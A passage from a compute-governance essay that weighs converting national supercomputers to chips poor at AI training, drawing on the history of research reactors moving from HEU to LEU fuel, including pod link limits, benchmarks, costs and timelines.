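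By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the run took about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The announcement doesn't give the run's duration or the hardware's utilisation. At 10 percent of peak 16-bit throughput, the run would have taken about 19 days, and at 2 percent about three months.

The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) guessed that all of Fugaku could train a model with 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. The guess multiplies both the parameters and the training tokens of Fugaku-LLM by 11.5, the ratio of the whole machine to the part used for that model. But training compute depends on the product of the two, so the larger run would need about 130 times as much computing. Even on the whole machine, it would take 11.5 times as long as Fugaku-LLM did, or roughly seven months to three years. It would use 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>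 FLOP, close to the training compute of DeepSeek-R1.

A Chinese project called BaGuaLu worked at a larger scale, and in 2022 it reported training a model of 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on the new Sunway supercomputer. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. The new Sunway has 102,400 processors and a 16-bit peak of about 5.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so utilisation was about 18 percent. Two Chinese processor-only machines have thus trained AI at more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

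Scientific centres with standard AI chips do not always use them well. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes a French model trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer, which has 1,456 H100s. Training on 2.3 trillion tokens took about three months and 574,564 chip-hours, so each H100 averaged about 47 trillion operations a second, or 5 percent of its peak. LineShine's processors reached 38 trillion, but only after a large team had tuned the program to compete for a prize. This suggests that an inspector cannot judge how fast a machine could train a model from what its ordinary users achieve.

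Matsuoka, whose centre runs Fugaku, said in Data Center Dynamics' *The role of state supercomputers* that the machine was still very fast for AI by global standards, but slower than what OpenAI had assembled. The gap has grown because AI companies have bought far more chips. It would matter less under a compute cap that removed those companies' accelerators, since processor-only machines such as Fugaku could then be among the fastest left for training.

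### Why double precision sets a floor

A designer could make LineShine worse at AI by removing the circuits that speed up low-precision arithmetic. The effect would be limited because its double-precision circuits can also multiply low-precision numbers. LineShine's peak in double precision is 2.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If it could use only those circuits, and utilisation stayed at 15.7 percent, it would sustain about 4.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At that rate, it would perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 27 days and complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about five years.

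The same floor applies to AMD's MI430X. Without its low-precision units, each accelerator has a peak of 288 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, ten thousand of them would sustain 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in ten days.

Another company, NextSilicon, is developing a chip specifically for scientific computing. Its article *The Next HPC Systems* argues that computing centres can no longer rely only on GPUs and need something that combines the strengths of GPUs and conventional processors. The article gives no training speeds. A chip that is better than a GPU for science can also be good at AI, so anyone proposing this one as a substitute would have to measure its performance on both.

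Removing the matrix units would leave a chip with only its slower general-purpose arithmetic. This might do fairly little harm to scientific computing. Matsuoka once told The Next Platform that only a few programs that simulate physics directly use dense matrices. Domke (2021) found that 9 percent of the packages in a large collection of scientific software directly depended on standard libraries for dense matrix arithmetic. Including packages with indirect dependence, the share that matrix units could help was at most 51 percent, and many of those would benefit only in part.

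But programmers adapt their code to the hardware they have. Engineers have rewritten grid calculations on LineShine to use its matrix units, making the calculations up to 4.1 times as fast, according to Dongarra. Each year of such rewriting by scientists makes the units harder to remove.

A more promising design would keep the memory fast and reduce the arithmetic capacity. Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's double-precision peak and, on the table's assumptions, 14 percent of its training speed, but 73 percent of its HPCG score. Fugaku uses 3 percent of its peak on HPCG, so a designer might hope to remove nine tenths of its arithmetic capacity without slowing that kind of work.

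A tenfold cut in arithmetic speed would slow other scientific programs. It would lower Fugaku's ratio from about 3.3 double-precision operations per byte read from memory to 0.33. The ratio is 1.5 for Vera Rubin and 0.21 for AMD's MI455X. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that slow arithmetic would already limit much scientific code on Vera Rubin and most of it on the MI455X. A designer could therefore probably halve Fugaku's arithmetic speed with a tolerable loss of scientific performance, but not cut it tenfold. Halving it would lengthen the time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP from 55 to 110 days, if utilisation stayed the same.

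These calculations make conversion look difficult, because a machine big enough for national-scale simulation can cross the draft's limit within months, whichever of these designs it uses. To take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a machine would have to sustain less than 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the training speed of about 84 LineShine processors. If the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the machine could be a hundred times as fast. Fugaku would then be slow enough, but LineShine would be five times too fast.

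A large enough system can also make up for unsuitable chips. Six machines like LineShine, if they could work together without losing performance, would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four months. They would need roughly 250 megawatts, since one LineShine draws about 42 at full load. A limit on the type of chip would therefore also require a limit on how many chips a country's centres could hold.

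Availability is another obstacle. LineShine's processors are Chinese and custom-made, and few other countries could count on buying them. Japan built the machine closest to the memory-rich design, but its next flagship will be its first to use GPUs, with Nvidia leading the GPU design, according to insideHPC's *RIKEN Teams with Fujitsu and NVIDIA on FugakuNEXT HPC-AI Platform* (2025).

### Machines for one kind of simulation

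A machine that cannot do general arithmetic quickly would be of little use for training large models. The best-known example is Anton, a series of protein simulators from D. E. Shaw Research. Much of each Anton chip consists of fixed circuits that calculate the force between two atoms. Anton is far faster than general-purpose computers of its time at molecular dynamics, which tracks the motion of every atom in small time steps. Anton is probably the closest substitute to low-enriched fuel, because those circuits cannot multiply the large matrices that training requires.

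Because such hardware is specialised for one kind of calculation, a centre that served climate scientists, astronomers and chemists would need a different machine for each, and someone would have to design chips for fields too small to pay for them. Scientists also change their methods. Many now calculate the forces between atoms with a small neural network, which is more accurate than the older formulas but needs matrix arithmetic. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) reports a program of this kind for the Fugaku supercomputer. A chip with a fixed formula for the forces could not run such a program well.

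Special-purpose machines could still be useful for one or two large fields. Molecular dynamics is the obvious choice, since it uses a good deal of the computing time on most national machines and a dedicated design, Anton, has already worked.

### Slow links between small groups of chips

A government could instead let centres keep ordinary accelerators but slow down the links between chips. Small groups of chips, called pods, would have fast internal links and very slow links to other pods. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list this approach among the technical tools for a pause in AI training. They took it largely from Scher and Thiergart, who worked out a detailed example.

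Scher and Thiergart wanted data centres to be able to run finished models but not train new ones. When many pods train one model, each works on different data, and they regularly combine the corrections they have calculated. Each set of corrections is about as large as the model. A pod running a finished model only has to receive questions and send back text.

Scher and Thiergart took their numbers from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. Each group produced about 812 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds. To allow for better methods, they assumed that developers could send a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often. They then set the limit about 100 times below the resulting rate, so that training would run about 100 times slower.

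| Data rate into or out of one pod | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B | 131,000 |
| Training with much less communication | 13.1 |
| Proposed limit | 0.125 |
| Running the finished model | 0.085 |

At the proposed limit, loading the model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the owner would need occasional periods of fast access. Scher and Thiergart present the figures as an illustration, not a final rule. Inspectors could check such limits physically, and governments could relax them by changing the network equipment. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a country leaving the agreement could change the equipment just as easily.

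The limit also does not restrain a single pod. At the training speed the draft agreement assumes, 128 H100s reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three months. They would need 25 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, so capping pods at this size could prevent the largest runs but not runs just above the draft's ban threshold.

### Training with less communication

Scher and Thiergart's hundredfold savings came from small experiments. In one, researchers trained a model with 150 million parameters and combined results only every 500 steps, with little loss in performance. In a later test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than it would with ordinary training when results were combined every 125 steps. Another group compressed the data by a factor of 117, but only while adapting an existing model.

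Results from 2025 and 2026 have strengthened the assumption. As Rahman recounts, a method published in 2025 let chips continue training while they exchanged results. In 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed the exchanged data by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and their chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. A Google team also showed in 2026 that one training run could combine different kinds of chips and continue despite partial failures.

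With these methods, groups that rarely exchange results produce diverging results. Rahman estimates that this wastes more computing as a developer adds groups, so the largest runs would be the least efficient. Rahman still concludes that limiting the size of each cluster would not reliably prevent large training runs, and recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting memory as well.

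Scher and Thiergart's limit of one megabit a second is about 100 times lower than the connection speed Rahman considers. If researchers cut communication by another factor of 100, that margin would disappear. The first hundredfold savings appeared within a few years, so a limit based on present methods might not stay effective for long.

### What slow links do to simulations

A more basic problem with slow links is that they slow large scientific simulations more than training. A developer can let each pod train alone for many steps, since small differences between the pods even out later. The parts of a climate model cannot run alone in this way, because neighbouring cells have to exchange data at nearly every step.

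Suppose each pod simulates a cube of air with 1,000 cells along each side, or a billion cells. At each step, it has to send the data for the 6 million cells on its six faces. If each cell has five quantities, such as temperature and wind speed, stored in 8 bytes each, that is 240 megabytes. Sending it would take about 5 milliseconds over an ordinary data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second, but 32 minutes at the proposed limit. If the pod needed one second to compute the step, the simulation would run about 1,900 times slower, compared with 100 times slower for training.

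A looser limit would not solve the problem. At 13.1 megabytes a second, training with less communication would run at full speed, but the simulation would spend 18 seconds exchanging data after each second of computing. These numbers are illustrative. Programmers can reduce the exchanges somewhat by having neighbouring pods compute overlapping cells, but the simulation would need a far larger reduction to run at full speed too.

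Molecular dynamics would suffer in a different way. A program that simulates 149 nanoseconds a day in steps of a millionth of a nanosecond completes more than 1,700 steps every second. Fugaku's network makes this possible because it can pass a message between processors in 0.49 microseconds. At one megabit a second, a pod could send about 72 bytes per step, enough for the positions of three atoms.

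Some of the largest projects depend on the whole network. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a brain with 100 trillion synapses on LineShine. The simulation could not run in separate pods because, by Dongarra's account, it used 18,432 nodes and had to broadcast the firing of its 86 billion neurons among them.

Pods would still suit most jobs, since the typical accelerator job on Perlmutter uses only four chips. A country could divide most of its scientific accelerators into pods and keep a few fully connected machines under guard for the largest simulations. Those machines would also be the most useful for frontier training, much as the reactors that were hardest to convert used most of the HEU.

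Designers might also look for a network that favours simulations. Fugaku connects each processor directly to ten others, which suits simulations where neighbouring cells exchange data. But researchers trained a language model, Fugaku-LLM, on the same network, so neighbour-to-neighbour links alone are not enough of an obstacle.

### Two chips that Nvidia made worse on purpose

Nvidia has twice sold chips that it had deliberately made worse at one use. In 2021 it introduced gaming cards that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, hoping that miners would leave them for gamers. By mid-2022 miners were running the cards at full speed. The circuits needed for fast mining were still on the chip, and thousands of people had a financial reason to get them working.

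The second chip was the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the US export rules. Its arithmetic is much slower than the H100's, so it trains models slowly, but according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, it runs finished models about 20 percent faster. IFP reported in 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility that trained a large model. IFP relied on Tencent's own description of the model and inferred the size of the cluster from how long the training would otherwise have taken. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the US government considered the H20 exports a breach of its rules on supercomputers.

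Unlike the limit on the mining cards, the H20's weakness was physical, and there is no sign that anyone removed it. But an owner with enough H20s could accept that each one was slow, and IFP was writing about an order for roughly 1.3 million. This suggests building scientific hardware without the unwanted circuits and keeping count of the chips.

The H20 also shows that being poor at training is no longer enough to keep a chip out of frontier development. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. Both methods depend mainly on running models, which the H20 does well. Scher and Thiergart's pods would allow this work too, because they are meant to run finished models at full speed. To be kept out of frontier development entirely, scientific hardware would also have to be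 slow at running large models. That would be hard with the memory-rich design, since running a model depends heavily on memory speed.

### A benchmark for substitutes

No existing benchmark measures how well a supercomputer built for science could train large models, which a conversion programme would need to know. The closest is the lower-precision companion to the main TOP500 test. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine ranked only fourth on this companion test. LineShine reached 7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on it, five times the rate Zhang and colleagues sustained in training. The test involves solving one enormous set of equations, so the result is weak evidence of how well a machine handles the memory and communication that training needs.

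A better benchmark would run the same simulations and the same training job on each candidate and on an AI machine that uses the same amount of electricity. It should weight the simulations by how much machine time scientists spend on each kind. A training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would be large enough to test the whole machine and take less than three hours at 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The benchmark should also measure how fast each machine runs a large trained model.

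A candidate might pass if it ran simulations at least 90 percent as fast as the AI machine and trained models at least 100 times slower. A comparison of individual processors puts LineShine's training slowdown closer to six times. The exact pass mark would depend on how many machines a country could keep and how long other governments would need to respond to a violation.

The training test would be useful only if the engineers running it tried to make the machine train models as fast as possible. Software changes alone made one training program five times faster on LineShine, and Fugaku's engineers made matrix multiplication six times faster. A centre that wanted its new machine approved would have no reason to look hard for such speedups. An independent team should therefore run the test, with several months of access and a reward for every improvement in training speed, and a new team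 should repeat it as training methods improve.

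## Who can make owners convert, who pays and how long it takes

If engineers built a chip that passed such a test, computing centres would still need a reason to buy it. Few reactor operators converted without pressure or payment. The United States controlled much of their fuel, wrote rules for its own reactors and paid a large part of the cost of conversion. Customers of medical isotope producers could also ask for a different product. Many owners converted as a result, though usually slowly.

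### Control of the fuel

For decades the United States was the largest supplier of HEU for research reactors. It exported 25.6 metric tons between 1957 and 1996, with a peak of more than 2,500 kilograms in 1967. Operators who used American fuel needed American approval for each new delivery. In 1977 the Carter administration announced that it would avoid new commitments to supply HEU unless a project had exceptional merit and clearly could not use less enriched fuel. Annual exports fell from nearly 700 kilograms in 1978 to about 160 in 1990.

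Congress made the policy binding in 1992 with the Schumer Amendment, which takes its name from the congressman Charles Schumer. Under the U.S. Code, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may license an export of HEU for a research reactor only if it finds that:

1. the reactor cannot use any available fuel or target of lower enrichment (a target is a piece of uranium that the operator irradiates to make isotopes);
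2. the recipient has promised to switch whenever the reactor can use one;
3. the US government is actively developing one.

Operators who refused to convert therefore could not keep buying American HEU, and the government could not demand conversion while neglecting the new fuel. The United States exported no HEU in 1995 or 1996, although exports had been falling long before the law.

Paul Leventhal and Alan Kuperman, then at the Nuclear Control Institute, a US advocacy group, argued in 1995 that operators accepted the costs and the loss of performance because the same rule applied to everyone, including their competitors. Under that rule, nobody would build a new reactor to run on HEU.

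American officials tried in the 1990s to persuade Germany to redesign the FRM II reactor in Munich for LEU, but it was built to use HEU. When the United States refused to supply the fuel, the owners used leftover stock and then Russian HEU. Export controls give a country leverage over reactor owners only while other suppliers impose similar conditions. American officials were also in a weak position to complain, because the Department of Energy had been planning its own HEU reactor, the Advanced Neutron Source, since about 1983. It dropped the project in 1995, mainly because of the cost.

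### The 1986 rule for American reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986) set a separate rule for American operators. New reactors had to use LEU unless they had a unique purpose. Existing ones had to replace their HEU once acceptable LEU fuel was available, but only if the federal government paid. Each operator had to submit a proposal every year. If the Department of Energy could not certify that it had the money, the operator could report this and try again 12 months later.

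The commission received more than 150 letters about its draft, and many of the writers asked who would pay for fuel, transport and legal challenges. It decided that the government should cover all the costs of conversion. It would also order each conversion itself, and its staff would defend the order if anyone demanded a hearing, so a university would not need to hire lawyers.

The rule set no deadline, because the commission saw only a residual risk of theft at these sites. Of the 28 reactors potentially affected, 16 had a first core that would last the reactor's lifetime, and the State Department saw no significant benefit in converting them. The commission included them anyway, partly to set an example for foreign operators.

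In 2008, 22 years after the NRC's conversion rule, five university reactors still ran on HEU, and three of them did not need a new type of fuel to convert. By 2016 only four NRC-licensed reactors still used HEU, and three of those needed a denser fuel that was not yet available. The rule did not apply to the two largest users of HEU, ATR and HFIR, because they belong to the Department of Energy.

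In January 2010, the commission denied a petition to amend the rule (Federal Register, 2010). The version in force in July 2026, *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium* in the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1986. One clause requires reactors exempt from using LEU to choose fuel enriched as close to 20 percent as is available and acceptable, an early form of stepwise conversion.

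### Medical isotopes and the export ban

Medical isotopes are the best test of whether money and market pressure can make owners convert, because producers sell them to customers. American doctors use technetium-99m in more than 40,000 procedures a day. It comes from molybdenum-99, which producers make by irradiating a uranium target in a reactor, dissolving it and extracting the isotope. Most targets used to contain HEU.

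Under the Schumer Amendment, foreign producers who wanted American HEU had to promise to switch to LEU targets. The Canadian company Nordion reportedly began lobbying for an exemption in 2003, and lobbyists warned of shortages in American hospitals. In 2005 Congress passed the Burr Amendment, which let producers in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands import HEU without that promise. Critics say it ended efforts to agree on a joint plan for conversion.

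In the same 2005 law, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether LEU targets could replace HEU ones, according to U.S. *Senate Report 111-120*. The academy's panel said in 2009 that producers could switch without raising costs by more than 10 percent, the limit Congress had set, according to *Diagnostic Imaging*.

Congress then reversed course with the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which banned exports of HEU for isotope production from January 2020. The act let the energy secretary postpone the ban by up to six years if LEU-based supplies were too small, and the Department of Energy did so in 2020. In December 2021 the secretaries of energy and health certified that supplies were sufficient, and the certification took effect on 2 January 2022, according to the Federal Register's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) for Medical Isotope Production*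 (2021).

### How the isotope producers switched

The dates below come from the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016) and NNSA (2023).

| Producer | Country | Began developing LEU targets | Completed the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | South Africa | 2007 | 2017 |
| Curium (earlier Mallinckrodt) | Netherlands | 2010 | 2018 |
| IRE | Belgium | 2010 | 2023 |
| ANSTO | Australia | – | always used LEU |

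Canada's large NRU reactor never switched, and its operator planned to end isotope production there in October 2016. In 2012, the Dutch and Belgian producers both expected to finish switching by 2015, but one finished three years late and the other eight years late.

An LEU target of the same design would yield about a fifth as much molybdenum-99 as an HEU target. The Dutch and Belgian producers raised the uranium density from about 1.9 to 2.6–2.8 grams per cubic centimetre, made the targets thicker or longer, and changed how they irradiated them. This raised the yield to about 80 percent of that of an HEU target, and they planned to make up the rest by irradiating more targets.

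Other problems appeared only when the companies tested the chemistry. Magnesium from the new aluminium casing clogged the filters that remove the uranium. Some producers found radioactive tungsten in the finished product and traced it to the electrodes used to weld the targets. NRG PALLAS, which irradiates Curium's targets at Petten, reports that the two companies had to redesign and qualify the whole supply chain, which took more than seven years.

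One supplier told the National Academies that the global producers were spending $25 million to $40 million each to eliminate HEU. The committee could not verify the figure, because the companies treat their costs as business secrets.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Supply of Medical Radioisotopes* (2012) modelled how much switching from highly enriched uranium would raise the price of molybdenum-99 at each stage of supply.

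| Stage | Modelled price rise |
|---|---|
| Reactor that irradiates the target | 3.6–36.8% |
| Processor that extracts the isotope | 6.3–42.8% |
| Manufacturer of technetium generators | 5.4–36.6% |
| Radiopharmacy | 1.1–7.8% |

A hospital would pay less than €1 more for a test that costs €245. But the agency warned that payers resisted even small increases, and that cheaper isotopes made with HEU would stay on the market for several years.

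The US government therefore helped both producers and hospitals. NNSA gave the foreign producers money and technical advice. From 2013 to 2025, Medicare, the public health insurer, paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without HEU, according to The ICE Community. That was far more than the modelled cost of the switch.

Funding was less effective at creating new American producers. NNSA offered up to $25 million per agreement to companies that could show substantial production by 2013, but none did. Two of the first four had suspended work by 2014. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission presentation still lists private financing as a difficulty. In 2026 Medicare introduced another $10 payment, for technetium from mostly American molybdenum-99, according to ASNC's *CMS finalizes hospital outpatient payments for 2026*.

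It is hard to tell which pressure mattered most. NTP used South African HEU, which an American export ban could not affect. The Dutch and Belgian producers started in 2010, when the producing countries agreed in principle to convert, more than two years before the act became law. The ban gave the remaining users of American HEU a deadline, but it did not start these conversions. Because the ban could be postponed, Congress did not have to risk a shortage for patients.

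Diplomats have little influence over whether Russia converts, but customers may have some. Russia wants to sell more isotopes abroad, and the National Academies suggested that foreign buyers could give it a reason to convert by insisting on isotopes made with low-enriched uranium.

### Who paid for reactor conversions

The US government paid for most of the early fuel development and for American university reactors' fuel, which it already supplied on loan. Its support was unsteady. For fiscal year 1991 the Department of Energy requested only $300,000 for the conversion programme, whose engineers wanted $15 million over five years to finish developing advanced fuels.

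Abroad, the terms depended on what each owner wanted. Chile agreed to convert only if it could make the new fuel itself, so its partners helped it build a factory, train staff and qualify the fuel. The conversion took ten years. Mexico preferred to deal with the IAEA rather than directly with the United States. Other sites received a load of fuel or an upgrade to their facilities.

Owners also got rid of their used fuel. Richer countries generally paid a fee to send it to the United States, while the US government often paid for shipments to Russia. In 2007 it provided $35 million to move Czech fuel containing 80 kilograms of HEU, or about $440,000 per kilogram of HEU. Operators still had to supply staff time, accept some loss of performance and, in some cases, pay more for later fuel.

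### Science as a customer for chips

Applying this record to computers requires inference at every step. As with HEU, few suppliers can make advanced chips, and the United States already controls their export. A government could copy the Schumer Amendment and let a computing centre buy AI accelerators only if no substitute could yet run its programs, a substitute was being developed, and the centre promised to switch once one could run them. The case of FRM II suggests that, for this to work, every country with an accelerator industry, including China, would have to apply the same conditions.

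Governments can also act more directly, because they pay for most national supercomputers and can specify the hardware in the contract. But they are now ordering machines for AI, much as the Department of Energy kept its own reactors on HEU while the NRC regulated university reactors.

Getting anyone to design the substitute is harder. Laboratories once influenced the industry by ordering the earliest and largest machines, but Dongarra and colleagues think they no longer can. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips for their own use. Other chip companies earn most of their money from AI and cloud customers, so they are reluctant to design for science. Even programmes that simulate nuclear weapons have not been able to commit their software to untested hardware.

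A compute cap could change this. If AI companies could no longer buy accelerators freely, chip companies would have spare capacity and more interest in scientific customers. They would also lose much of the revenue that pays for new designs, so governments would probably need to replace some of it.

### The cost of chips and software

There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of developing a chip that is good for science and poor at training AI models. Dongarra and colleagues say that prototypes of new scientific systems would need tens of millions of dollars, and a finished product would cost more.

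The price per centre would depend on how many centres took part. If development cost $500 million and each machine cost $600 million, sharing the development cost among 20 machines would add $25 million to each, or about 4 percent, while sharing it between two would add $250 million to each, or more than 40 percent.

The 1986 rule listed the costs that the government could cover, and most have an equivalent in computing.

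| Reactor cost | Possible equivalent for a computing centre |
|---|---|
| LEU fuel | Substitute chips |
| Remaining value of the HEU | Remaining value of the accelerators |
| Work to replace the fuel | Work to install the new machine |
| Revenue lost to shutdowns and more frequent refuelling | Machine time lost during the change |
| Transport of fuel | Transport of chips |
| Safety analysis and licensing | Tests of how well the machine trains AI |
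| Guarding HEU until it leaves | Guarding accelerators until they leave |

Rewriting software is not on the list because reactor conversion had no equivalent. Dongarra and colleagues report that scientists take a long time to adapt programs to new hardware, and that many programs still suit older kinds of machine. Research teams often depend on short grants from several sources. A conversion programme would have to pay programmers as well as chip designers, and keep paying them after the machine entered service.

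### Replacement cycles and AI timelines

If centres converted only when they replaced their machines, and each machine lasted six years, about a sixth of the centres would convert each year. The real pace may be slower. The TOP500 list is published twice a year, and November's list had 27 new systems. At that rate, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years.

AI companies are working to much shorter schedules than the reactor programme, which is 48 years old and unfinished. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is 15 months away. The company could miss that target. On a six-year cycle, about a fifth of scientific machines would come up for replacement by then, and their owners have probably ordered many of the new ones already.

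A computing programme that took as long as the Dutch isotope conversion would end in late 2033. To go faster, it would need a substitute chip that a manufacturer could make by modifying an existing one. Removing circuits might take about as long as adding monitoring mechanisms, which could take 18 months to four years. Meanwhile, programmers could start adapting their software on test machines.

Governments would also have to commit the money at the start. Under the 1986 rule, an operator could put off conversion year after year while it waited for a certificate of funding. A fixed deadline would help, with an exception for centres that have no working substitute, similar to the 2012 act's exception for isotope shortages. Someone other than the centre should decide whether the exception applies.

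If the deadline were close, waiting for normal replacement would be too slow, so governments might have to buy out machines early. Buying out a $600 million machine halfway through its life would cost about $300 million if its value fell evenly over time. Even with buyouts, a chip that took 18 months to develop would not be ready before the middle of 2028.
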